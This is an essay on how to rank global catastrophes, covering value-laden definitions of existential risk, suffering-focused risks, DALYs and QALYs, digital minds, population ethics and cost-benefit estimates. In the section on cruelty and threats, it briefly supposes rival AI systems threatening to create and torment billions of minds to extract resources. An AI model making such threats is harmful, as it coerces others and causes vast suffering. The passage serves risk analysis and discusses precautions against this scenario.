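Cremer and Kemp mainly object that words like "value" and "potential" sound neutral but bring in one group's ideal, which they call techno-utopian. This ideal combines the hope that technology will make humans into something better, the belief that we should maximise total wellbeing, and the belief that effects on the distant future matter most. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the view that we should maximise total wellbeing.

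Bostrom stated his ideal openly, but Cremer and Kemp think Ord's more abstract definition hides similar assumptions. For instance, *The Precipice* treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but they find no explanation of why humanity needs agriculture to fulfil its potential. Someone who cares mostly about virtue, freedom or equality might not consider such a return a catastrophe. They also think Ord's plan is circular, because humanity is supposed to make its potential safe before working out what that potential is, but it can't tell whether something is safe without knowing what it is.

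Cremer and Kemp would separate the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. Scientists could then estimate how likely an event is without first agreeing on the ideal future. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. For other outcomes, they suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, because it is easier to agree on those than on humanity's potential.

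The best reply is that the measure doesn't require anyone to choose an ideal. MacAskill writes that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. He wants humanity to reach what he calls viatopia, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, many futures are still open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. On this view, a lock-in is bad because it stops people from correcting their mistakes, whatever those turn out to be. DALYs also depend on value judgements, such as the weight of 0.011 for infertility.

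This reply works well for a doctrine that almost everyone would hate to live under, but less well for one that many people consider true. If a world government made a single religion permanent, believers might score the future at 95, while everyone else might score it at 5. Believers would not be persuaded that they should have kept their options open, since they think they already have the right answer, and viatopia is itself a fairly liberal ideal.

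Cremer and Kemp are therefore right that a single published fraction would express somebody's ideal. Publishing several fractions, each with the values used to calculate it, would answer much of their objection. They ask researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, which is easier when the formula has a separate term for value.

### Using a range

Even people who share an ideal would struggle to estimate the fraction of the future's value lost, because nobody has observed a permanent global lock-in or compared one with the future it replaced. Cremer and Kemp ask how large a loss must be, and how likely to be permanent, to count as existential. They doubt that two analysts working separately would give the same answer.

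A ranking could use a range instead. Suppose a panel of people with very different values estimates that a particular lock-in would destroy between 20 and 95 per cent of the future's value, and forecasters put its probability at 4 per cent. The expected loss is then between 0.8 and 3.8 per cent. If extinction has a probability of 1 per cent, the lock-in ranks higher whenever it destroys more than a quarter of the future's value. The panel could debate whether the loss exceeds a quarter, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

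The range of estimates wouldn't always affect the ranking. If the lock-in had a probability of 10 per cent, it would rank above extinction even on the lowest estimate. At 0.5 per cent, it would rank below extinction on every estimate, unless someone thought the lock-in worse than extinction. In such cases, better forecasts of its probability would be more useful than more moral philosophy.

Sorting events into broad bands would be even easier for the panel. The Lancet Commission already has a separate level for threats that could cause extinction. It could add another for events that most of the panel believes would permanently destroy more than half of the future's value. Forecasters would estimate the probability of a specific event, such as one government controlling every army for a century, and the panel would judge how bad it would be. Permanent disempowerment of people in good health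 could then appear in the pyramid without a DALY figure, though its place would depend on who sat on the panel.

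## The case for giving extreme suffering its own weight

On a scale where extinction scores 0, a future full of minds in agony could score far below 0, making it worse than extinction. Some writers think the AI outcomes most worth preventing are ones in which the victims stay alive in agony. They hold a suffering-focused view, meaning they consider preventing severe suffering more important than creating a comparable amount of happiness.

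In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected that Bostrom's definition of existential risk groups extinction with futures full of misery, although on many moral views extinction is not the worst outcome. They defined an s-risk as a risk of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", with significance judged relative to the suffering we should expect in the future anyway. In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Baumann required the suffering to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude, so factory farming doesn't qualify.

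A mostly happy future can still contain an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, so the event destroys hardly any of the future's value by most ways of adding it up. But the unhappy beings outnumber the people alive today by about a quadrillion to one.

### Putting the worst outcomes first

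People differ on how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering. Althaus and Gloor call this a person's exchange rate. Suppose a future contains a hundred happy lives for every life of torment. Someone who thinks ten happy lives outweigh one life of torment would welcome that future, but someone who requires a thousand would prefer it never to happen. Preventing extinction is good, by a person's own values, only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than their exchange rate.

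Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. Some prominent members of the effective altruism movement had told them the ratio was a million to one, but Althaus and Gloor thought nobody could know enough about the distant future to justify that number. They also point out that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely and extremely good futures, so a typical future could be much worse than the average.

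Althaus and Gloor also argue on practical grounds that a wonderful future requires almost everything to go right, while a few well-chosen precautions might be enough to avoid the very worst futures. Few people work on those precautions, so some easy ones probably remain. Like MacAskill, Althaus and Gloor care about what survival would be like as well as whether it happens, but they concentrate on the worst outcomes.

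The philosopher Simon Knutsson reaches a similar priority without adding up happiness and suffering. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) starts from ordinary cases of putting other people at risk. If an injured stranger will be in chronic pain for life without urgent treatment, it seems right to drive them to the hospital a little less carefully than usual, even though this puts pedestrians in slightly more danger. It seems wrong to drive like that just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the extra pleasure a pure benefit because it doesn't relieve anything bad.

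Settling the galaxy in the hope of creating vast happiness would also risk extreme suffering for a pure benefit. The victims couldn't consent, and the benefits would go to others, because a terrible future and a wonderful one would contain different individuals.

This argument is hard to limit to outer space. Every couple who have a child impose some risk of severe suffering on someone who can't consent, and Knutsson observes that not creating people is an exceptionally effective way to spare them disasters. Most of us think parents usually do nothing wrong by having children. If that's right, a pure benefit can justify some risk of extreme suffering, and the disagreement is about how much risk it can justify.

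### States worse than death

DALYs can't represent even a modest version of this priority, because disability weights are capped so that a year of torture never counts for more than a year of being dead, and it might well count for less. In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, a study of 210 health states, the highest weight was 0.741, for admission to intensive care. If torture had the same weight, a prisoner tortured from the age of 40 until he died at 86.6 would add 34.5 DALYs, while killing him on the first day would add 46.6. An agency that wanted to minimise DALYs would therefore have to prefer the decades of torture to his early death, even if he was begging to die.

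Health economists often compare medical treatments using a different unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health is worth 1 QALY and a year dead is worth 0, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from disability weights. It also goes below 0, for states that people consider worse than being dead.

The UK's current values are for health states described by the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each question has five possible answers, which makes 3,125 possible states. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) uses interviews about 102 of these states to estimate values for the rest. According to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 1,200 adults were interviewed in 2023, mostly over Zoom, and each valued ten states.

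The method is called composite time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years in a poor state of health, followed by death, and to say how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is six years, the state has a value of 0.6. People who would rather die at once than live through the ten years get a different question. They imagine ten years in full health followed by ten in the poor state, and again say how many years in full health would be just as good. Someone who answers four would give up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, which gives the state a value of −0.6.

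The worst combination has a value of −0.567, so ten healthy years followed by ten years in that state are worth about as much as 4.3 healthy years. If the prisoner spent 46.6 years in that state, he would lose 73 QALYs, compared with 46.6 if his captors killed him immediately. Measured in QALYs, the torture is therefore worse than the killing, and most people would agree.

But QALYs have a lower limit too. People can give up at most the ten healthy years they are offered, so the lowest value they can express in the interview is −1. Someone who thinks a year of torture is a hundred times as bad as a year of being dead cannot record that view.

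The value of the worst state also depends on the study. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, give −0.594 for the older UK set and −0.285 for an English set published in 2018. They caution that such differences may reflect how researchers asked the questions and modelled the answers, and that no external standard shows which values are accurate.

Negative values have a serious drawback in medicine. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) points out that prolonging the life of someone in a state with a negative value counts as a loss. If a treatment gives a patient in the worst state ten more years, it subtracts 5.67 QALYs, even if the patient is very glad to have them. The values come from members of the public imagining these states, but people who live in them usually consider their lives well worth living. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care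 Excellence has used the new values to assess treatments since August 2026, and Cheng and colleagues found that 1.2 per cent of adults in a 2017 English survey scored below 0 on them.

Schneider's objection is a good reason not to let strangers decide whose life is worse than death, but it is much weaker when the victims themselves are begging to die. A measure could allow negative values only for those who judge their own lives worse than death, but it may be impossible to ask victims that are animals or unfamiliar kinds of software.

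### Cruelty, threats and indifference

Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses and warns that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. In some, somebody wants to cause harm. For example, a sadistic or vengeful dictator might use advanced technology to torture enemies on a scale that earlier tyrants couldn't manage. The motives in this scenario are the least speculative, since Hitler and Stalin had power over millions of people, but that doesn't settle whether such a regime could last.

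The speculative part is the scale. Knutsson observes that if the number of beings is fixed, the amount of misery is relatively limited, even if their lives are horrible and very long. A dictator who tormented everyone on Earth would cause appalling suffering, but he could cause vastly more if he could create new victims.

Conflict between AI systems is more speculative. Suppose one powerful system cares about welfare and a rival does not. The rival could threaten to create a billion suffering minds unless the first system gives up territory or computing power. If the first system refuses, the rival might carry out the threat so that others believe its future threats. Hostage-takers and warring states have long made threats like this, but nobody has seen AI systems do so with resources of their own. For this to happen, the systems would also have to be good at making threats and bad at reaching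 agreements that benefit both.

Baumann (2017) suggests giving AI systems surrogate goals as a precaution. A system with a surrogate goal would care about preventing something harmless, such as the creation of a particular meaningless object, as much as it cares about preventing suffering. A rival could then gain just as much by threatening to make the object, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. Baumann thinks the idea is promising but isn't sure how best to prevent s-risks from AI.

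People could use sentient software on a mass scale without wanting to hurt it. Baumann compares this to factory farming, which exists because people want cheap meat and don't care enough about the animals. Animals evolved to feel pain because it helps them learn what to avoid, and developers might find that something like pain also helps software workers learn. An AI system could also cause suffering by simulating people to predict human behaviour, and a firm could cause it by selling violent games with sentient characters.

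The economic part of this scenario is believable, because indifference and the profit motive already cause suffering in factory farming. However, the scenario depends on software being able to suffer, which nobody has established.

### Can software suffer?

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked respondents to consider only minds whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 academics in philosophy, cognitive science and other fields, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no particular expertise.

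| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create them? | 73% |
| Will they exist by 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |

Caviola and Saad also asked how fast the population would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and a trillion within ten. Once someone has trained such a system, copying it might take few resources. But answers varied enormously, and the mean time to reach a trillion was almost 500 years, even excluding people who answered "never".

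Respondents' median rating for the overall welfare of digital minds in the first decade was 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), and about 20 per cent expected it to be negative. Optimists thought that developers might design digital minds to enjoy their work, or that happy ones might be more productive. Pessimists worried about painful training and about users treating digital minds as tools. Positive overall welfare wouldn't rule out an s-risk, because billions could suffer while many more were happy.

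The medians depend heavily on who took part. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that study digital minds, and warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider the subject important. The median probability given for digital minds by 2040 was about 50 per cent among researchers in the field and 15 per cent among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so the comparison is inconclusive, but the gap is a reason not to treat 40 per cent as the view of experts in general.

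Belief in machine sentience usually rests on functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. One argument for it uses a thought experiment in which chips that do exactly the same job replace a person's brain cells one at a time. The person's behaviour would never change, and it would be strange if their experience faded while they went on talking about it as before.

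The philosopher Ned Block has challenged functionalism by imagining the whole population of China using radios to pass signals to each other in the same pattern as the cells of a brain in pain. It is hard to believe that the nation as a whole would be in pain, separately from any of its citizens. Other sceptics, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, suspect that experience depends on being alive, in which case even a perfect simulation of a brain would feel nothing.

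Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents had narrower doubts. One was that AI systems may lack structures that consciousness requires, because they acquire their abilities in a different order from animals. Another was that today's systems, if they are not conscious, show that a machine can do a great deal of intellectual work without conscious experience. A third was that people readily see human qualities in chatbots, which could make digital minds seem closer than they are.

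These doubts are serious, but they don't justify assigning zero probability to software suffering, because nobody has a reliable test for sentience. Joanna Bryson and others have warned that concern for machines could leave people worse off, and that harm would be for no reason if the machines felt nothing. Someone who is sure that software can't suffer can still give extra weight to extreme suffering in humans and animals, though this rules out the largest scenarios.

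### If nobody were left to suffer

Critics object that a suffering-focused view could imply that human extinction would be good. If a virus painlessly made everyone sterile and the last people died in comfort, human suffering would end, and someone who gave suffering enough weight relative to happiness would have to consider this an improvement.

Althaus and Gloor reply that people who hold the view should cooperate with those who want humanity to survive. Each side can get more of what it wants by compromising than by fighting, for example by supporting AI safety measures that reduce both dangers. They also think people unsure of their moral views have a reason to keep humanity's options open.

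Knutsson says that an extinction in which people die against their will should be treated much like any other mass death. In his view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, but extinction isn't a separate moral concern and a lifeless planet isn't a disaster.

These replies give good reasons not to cause an extinction, but they don't show that a painless one would be bad. Knutsson largely accepts this. Many people are more confident that such an extinction would be a terrible loss than they are in any theory about suffering. They can reasonably reject a theory that denies the loss, but they would not have to reject a milder version. Someone who thinks ten happy lives outweigh one life of torment, and who expects a hundred happy lives for every life of torment, would still see extinction as an enormous loss.

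### Whether anyone can rank such risks

Another objection is that s-risks are too speculative to rank beside diseases or wars. Baumann answers that they could come about in many unrelated ways, so at least one might be fairly likely to happen even if each is improbable. If there were twenty independent ways, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5 per cent. His argument assumes that technology will keep advancing, that it will make vast suffering easier to cause, and that those in power may not care enough to prevent it, and he considers each assumption plausible.

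So the risk may not be negligible, but the 9.5 per cent is right only if the ways are independent. If most of them require sentient software, and software can't be sentient, then those are all ruled out together. Neither Baumann nor Althaus and Gloor estimate the overall probability, and the 2022 forecasting tournament covered only catastrophes that kill people. An s-risk with a probability of 1 per cent would rank very differently from one with a probability of one in a million, and present evidence is hardly enough to tell them apart.

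A government can still act without a ranking if a measure has other benefits. Knutsson recommends helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. Such help relieves suffering now and may discourage later wars, which he regards as perhaps the leading risk factor for s-risks.

### Extra weight or a longer scale

One can also take extreme suffering seriously without giving it special priority. On an ordinary utilitarian view, a unit of suffering is exactly as bad as a unit of happiness is good. If a billion minds were in agony, their suffering would already have a huge effect on the total, and giving it extra weight might seem like counting it twice.

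Suppose a billion digital minds, each with a human capacity for welfare, spend ten years in a state with a value of −1. They would add nothing to a count of DALYs because they aren't human. If the count included them but kept the cap on disability weights, they would add 10 billion DALYs, close to the Lancet Commission's figure for malicious AI. If it also allowed states worse than death, each year would count as a loss of 2, one for the fall from full health to 0 and one for the fall from 0 to −1, for a total of 20 billion. Giving ten times as much weight to the part below 0 would raise the total to 110 billion.

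Most of the disagreement with DALYs therefore doesn't require a suffering-focused view. Anyone who thinks that digital minds can suffer, and that some lives are worse than death, has reason to count those minds and extend the scale to cover such lives. People who agree about everything else could still reject the tenfold weight. Ten years of torment for a billion minds would be a twentieth as bad as the sudden death of all eight billion people without that weight, and over a quarter as bad with it.

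## Whether people who are never born count as a loss

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the difference between peace and the first war is bigger than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much bigger, because only the second would end human history. If the whole history humanity could have were a day, only a fraction of a second of it would have passed.

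Counting DALYs supports the majority view that the first 99 per cent of deaths in a sudden extinction are a greater loss than the last 1 per cent. Of the 400 billion DALYs that the extinction would cause, the first 99 per cent of deaths account for 396 billion and the last 1 per cent for only 4 billion. Adding the life-years of future people reverses this, because the last 1 per cent of deaths then account for quadrillions of lost life-years. Whether to add them depends partly on whether it is a loss when someone never exists.

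People can also agree with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad without thinking that anyone loses by never being born. He pointed out that some people see little value in a larger sum of happiness but care a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements may lie centuries ahead.

### Three reasons to avert a DALY

Campbell considers three possible reasons to avert DALYs: to improve particular people's health, to bring the population closer to an ideal of health, or to add years of healthy life to the world. All three support curing a man of tuberculosis, but they have different implications when a policy changes who is born.

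The aim of improving particular people's health is hard to apply to the Zika virus, which can give babies abnormally small heads and underdeveloped brains. Before the epidemic, Brazil reported about 200 cases of this condition a year. Between November 2015 and February 2016, it reported 5,280. By one estimate, each case caused about 30 DALYs. Health agencies advised couples to postpone pregnancy, and a network of clinics in Puerto Rico gave free contraception to women who wanted to wait.

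If a couple followed this advice to delay pregnancy and had a healthy child a year later, they averted DALYs. But they didn't improve any child's health. The child who would have had brain damage never existed, and the healthy child, who came from a different egg and sperm, was a different person. If the point of averting DALYs is to make particular people healthier, the advice did nothing for children, which is hard to believe.

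The second answer avoids this problem. The World Health Organization describes DALYs as measuring the gap between the actual population and an ideal one in which everyone lives to an advanced age without disease. That gap narrows if a healthy child is born instead of a sick one, even if the two would be different people.

Almost every new person widens the gap between actual and ideal health that DALYs measure. Campbell supposes that treating a couple's infertility averts 5 DALYs for the couple, in a country where people live to 80 on average. If the ideal lifespan is 86.6 years, their child can expect to fall 6.6 years short, which adds 6.6 DALYs. By this measure, the treatment makes the world's health worse by 1.6 DALYs, even though the couple are better off and nobody is worse off.

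The same reasoning can favour extinction. Sudden extinction would cause a one-time loss of 400 billion DALYs. If humanity survived and kept losing 2.8 billion DALYs a year, as it did in 2023, its losses would pass 400 billion after about 143 years. From then on, survival would have led to more ill health than extinction. Campbell concludes that the ideal, if anything, supports bringing extinction forward.

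Measuring the average gap per person instead of the total would fix the infertility case, since a child who lives as long as everyone else leaves the average unchanged. But Parfit imagined a world that contains only Adam and Eve, who have wonderful lives, and then the same world with a quadrillion more people whose lives are almost as good. Judging the two worlds by average quality of life would rank the second as worse, which is absurd.

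The remaining answer is that health policy should add as many years of healthy life as possible, whether by helping people who exist or by creating new ones. This supports the advice on Zika and also the treatment of infertility, which would now be worth about 85 healthy years, 5 for the couple and up to 80 for the child. Extinction would count as a vast loss because it prevents so many healthy years.

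Counting people who are never born as a loss would also mean counting extra births as health gains, and few health ministers would accept the results. Persuading a couple to have one more child would add about 80 years of life, compared with 46.6 for saving a 40-year-old. A clinic that helped a teenager avoid an unwanted pregnancy would have to record a large loss unless she had a child later instead.

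Campbell admits that some people will find this answer odd, but thinks it is the only one of the three that suits the Lancet Commission, because the other two don't give a sensible account of extinction. His case is strongest for distant extinctions. If everyone died next year, eight billion particular people would lose decades of life, so the aim of improving particular people's health would give us a strong reason to prevent it. That aim fails for an extinction a century from now, because the victims might not exist at all if we chose a different policy today.

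### No one to lose anything

Suppose Anna and Ben decide not to have a daughter who would have been happy. They may regret this later, but it is hard to name anyone else who is worse off. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so the daughter who was never born does not count as a loss.

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave this view its slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), he argued that unborn people are not a special kind of people, waiting somewhere to be born. Decades later, he had given up utilitarianism but kept this argument, holding that parents don't give life to a child because, until the child exists, there is nobody to receive it.

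If he is right, the DALY count makes no mistake when it leaves out the people whose births the sterility virus prevents.

The best reply to Narveson concerns miserable lives. Suppose Anna and Ben's daughter would live for three years in constant pain and then die. Almost everyone thinks the couple have a strong reason not to conceive her. But if nobody can gain by coming into existence, it seems that nobody can lose by it either. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick, 2014) defends the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living.

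On one view, we have a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Promises are similar, in that you have a reason not to make a promise you will break, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. The comparison makes the view look less arbitrary, but using the view to add up outcomes leads to a serious problem. If humanity survives, some future lives will be miserable and will count against survival, while the happy ones will count for nothing, so a painless extinction comes out as better.

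### People who exist only because of the choice

Under the person-affecting view, harm to people who don't exist yet can still count. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagined a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. Parfit assumed that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank. The leak is therefore worse for them, although none of them existed when he failed to check it.

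Large decisions usually change who is born. If your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have been someone else. A new railway or tax changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and the effects spread with each generation. Parfit thought that after a century or two, nobody alive would have been born if the community had chosen differently. He asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

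Suppose a government chooses a cheap energy policy that makes life in the 23rd century much worse, though still worth living. The people of that century can't complain that the policy harmed them, since without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. On the person-affecting view, the policy isn't worse for any of them, so their lower quality of life doesn't count against it. Parfit thought this was clearly false. He held the No-Difference view, on which lowering the quality of future people's lives is just as bad even if no particular person is worse off.

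Defenders of the person-affecting view have tried to widen it. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) describes versions that count everyone who will exist whatever we do. In the online discussion of the essay, Carl Shulman pointed out that small changes alter the identity of everyone not yet conceived, so these versions would need to compare counterparts or population sizes instead of particular people. A comparison of counterparts could match the first child born in 2200 under one policy with the first child born that year under the other.

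Matching counterparts gives sensible answers about Zika and the energy policy. Two populations of the same size can be compared person by person, and the one with worse lives is worse. If one population is larger, the people left over have no counterparts and are not counted. This is probably the best version of the view for practical purposes, but Narveson's original reason for the view doesn't support it, because the child with the damaged brain and the healthy child born a year later are different people, and neither would have been better off if the other had existed instead.

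Someone can therefore believe it is bad if later generations live worse lives than other people would have lived in their place, but not bad if there are no later generations.

### Broome's case against neutrality

Most of us are neutral about adding people to the population, without having a theory about it. When a government makes roads safer, it saves some people who go on to have children and grandchildren. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) observed that economists who value road safety regularly ignore the wellbeing of these descendants, though together they may have far more of it than the people saved. He shares the intuition that adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself, at least if the person's life would be neither terrible nor extraordinarily good, but he argues that we must give it up.

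Adding a person to the world cannot be neutral in the sense that the worlds with and without her are equally good. If it were, a world with an extra woman who lives 40 good years would be exactly as good as a world without her, and so would a world in which she lives 80 good years. It would then make no difference whether she lives 40 good years or 80, which is plainly false.

A more careful version says that adding her makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly equal either. Some choices do seem to be like this. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French forces, and it may be that neither option was better and that they were not equally good. Broome's main argument is against this version. Suppose there are three possible worlds, which differ only in how many good years two people live:

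| World | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 years | never exists |
| B | 80 years | 40 years |
| C | 60 years | 80 years |

B adds the woman to A and changes nothing else, so if adding her is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the woman gains far more than the man loses and the worse-off person does better. C therefore can't be worse than A. But the man lives twenty years less in C than in A, and the only other difference is that the woman has been added, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral change should together be bad, so C should be worse than A. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it cancels out the harm to the man.

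Greedy neutrality would undermine ordinary judgements about policy. Broome expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to make the world's population larger or smaller than it would otherwise have been. Population changes tend to last for generations, so this one could easily involve more people than the deaths do. If the change is neutral and greedy, it will probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, and global warming will not count as bad.

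Extinction would kill eight billion people, which is supposed to make it terrible on the person-affecting view. It would also prevent an enormous number of births. If the absence of those births is neutral in the greedy way, meaning that it can make an outcome neutral overall even when the outcome includes something bad, then extinction would be neither better nor worse than survival, despite the deaths.

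One could try to avoid this problem by comparing each pair of worlds only for the people who exist in both. A is then better than C, because the man lives longer, and C is better than B. But A and B are equally good, because the man lives 80 years in each. These comparisons form a cycle, so they can't be used to rank the three worlds. That might be acceptable when someone is choosing between two options, but not when ranking threats.

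The best reply, which Broome himself suggests, is that neutrality may be true of our duties even if it is false of what makes the world better. Anna and Ben might improve the world by having their daughter and still do nothing wrong if they don't. Likewise, governments might have no duty to bring future generations into existence. This seems right about couples, and it could also matter when a government decides how much to tax people to prevent extinction. But it doesn't support neutrality in a measure of how bad extinction would be, because such a measure compares outcomes, not duties.

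Giving up neutrality doesn't automatically make every missing life-year a loss. Broome's argument allows for a single neutral level of wellbeing, where adding someone above that level makes the world better and adding someone below it makes the world worse. If typical lives are above the level, losing the future is a catastrophe on the scale Parfit had in mind. If the level is so high that typical lives fall below it, the world is better with fewer of them. Broome says we don't yet know enough about the value of population to tell whether adding to it is good or bad.

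### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit's question had used 99 per cent, but the researchers chose 80 to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the gap between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or the gap between 80 and 100 per cent was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the second gap as finding extinction uniquely bad.

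The participants were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 students at the University of Oxford. Each saw either the original question or one of four variations. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants were told to consider the long-term consequences and that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. In the fourth, they read that any survivors' descendants would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, in a world better than today's in every conceivable way. The students saw only the original or the fourth variation.

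| Version of the question | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| Consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages show how many participants found extinction uniquely bad. Parfit was right that most people don't, at least at first. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the victims and forgot about the future. The results for zebras and sterility fit this explanation, since both versions make the immediate horror less vivid. However, the effect of sterility among Americans was not statistically significant. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

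Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people who considered preventing existential catastrophes the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting, and 95 per cent did so when told about the very good future.

These answers show that the public's first reaction is closer to the DALY count than to Parfit's view, and that it isn't very stable. Schubert and colleagues caution that the unprompted answers may not be people's considered views. The prompted answers may not be either, because a text that reminds people of the long-term future might correct an oversight but might also hint at the answer the researchers want.

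The answers are even weaker evidence on whether never-born people count. Participants given the version with the very good future were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some of the 77 per cent may have been responding to that loss. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent said human extinction would be bad. When asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, respondents averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only a little above the midpoint. They seem to have been much surer that extinction is bad than that extra people are good.

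Researchers already use surveys to set disability weights, and a survey could also set a weight for the never-born, but the result would depend heavily on the wording, as the range from 23 to 77 per cent suggests. Even a unanimous public could also be wrong about a moral question, as majorities have been about slavery. Opinion data are more useful for estimating what voters would tolerate.

### What the interests of living people justify

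Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments have enough reason to prevent extinction without counting the never-born as a loss. If they are right, the dispute about the never-born matters less. They want future generations to matter in politics, but think no democracy could keep a policy that treated the absence of those generations as an overwhelming loss. Such a policy would justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would soon remove the government responsible. Shulman and Thornley therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

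Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. They combine these estimates into a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe over a hundred years, or about 1.85 per cent over the next ten. This gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

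Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes better vaccines and protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation values each life saved by a safety measure at $7 million or more, which makes the programme worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

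On less cautious assumptions, the benefits are over twenty times the cost. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the risk over the decade is 1.85 per cent, that is about one-thirtieth of it, which seems achievable. If the risk is a tenth as high, the programme must remove a third of it, which seems difficult. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk from AI well below Ord's figure, so the lower risk is worth taking seriously.

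The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds, without placing any value on future generations, that in most scenarios it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) gives his basic reasoning: if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than America's yearly output per person of about $86,000. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts his main conclusion but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending.

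In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh reports that Jones's baseline figure for entirely selfish people is above 8 per cent of GDP. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value, but his case for spending more doesn't depend on their having any.

Leaving out the never-born changes how preventing extinction compares with other causes. Lewis assumed that the people then alive would lose 247 billion life-years to extinction, that its probability was 1 per cent per century, and that $1 billion a year would cut this risk by a hundredth. The average cost came to $9,200 per life-year saved. This is good value by the standards of hospitals in rich countries, but malaria nets save a life-year for about $100. On these assumptions, preventing extinction is still worth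 paying for but is no longer the obvious first choice.

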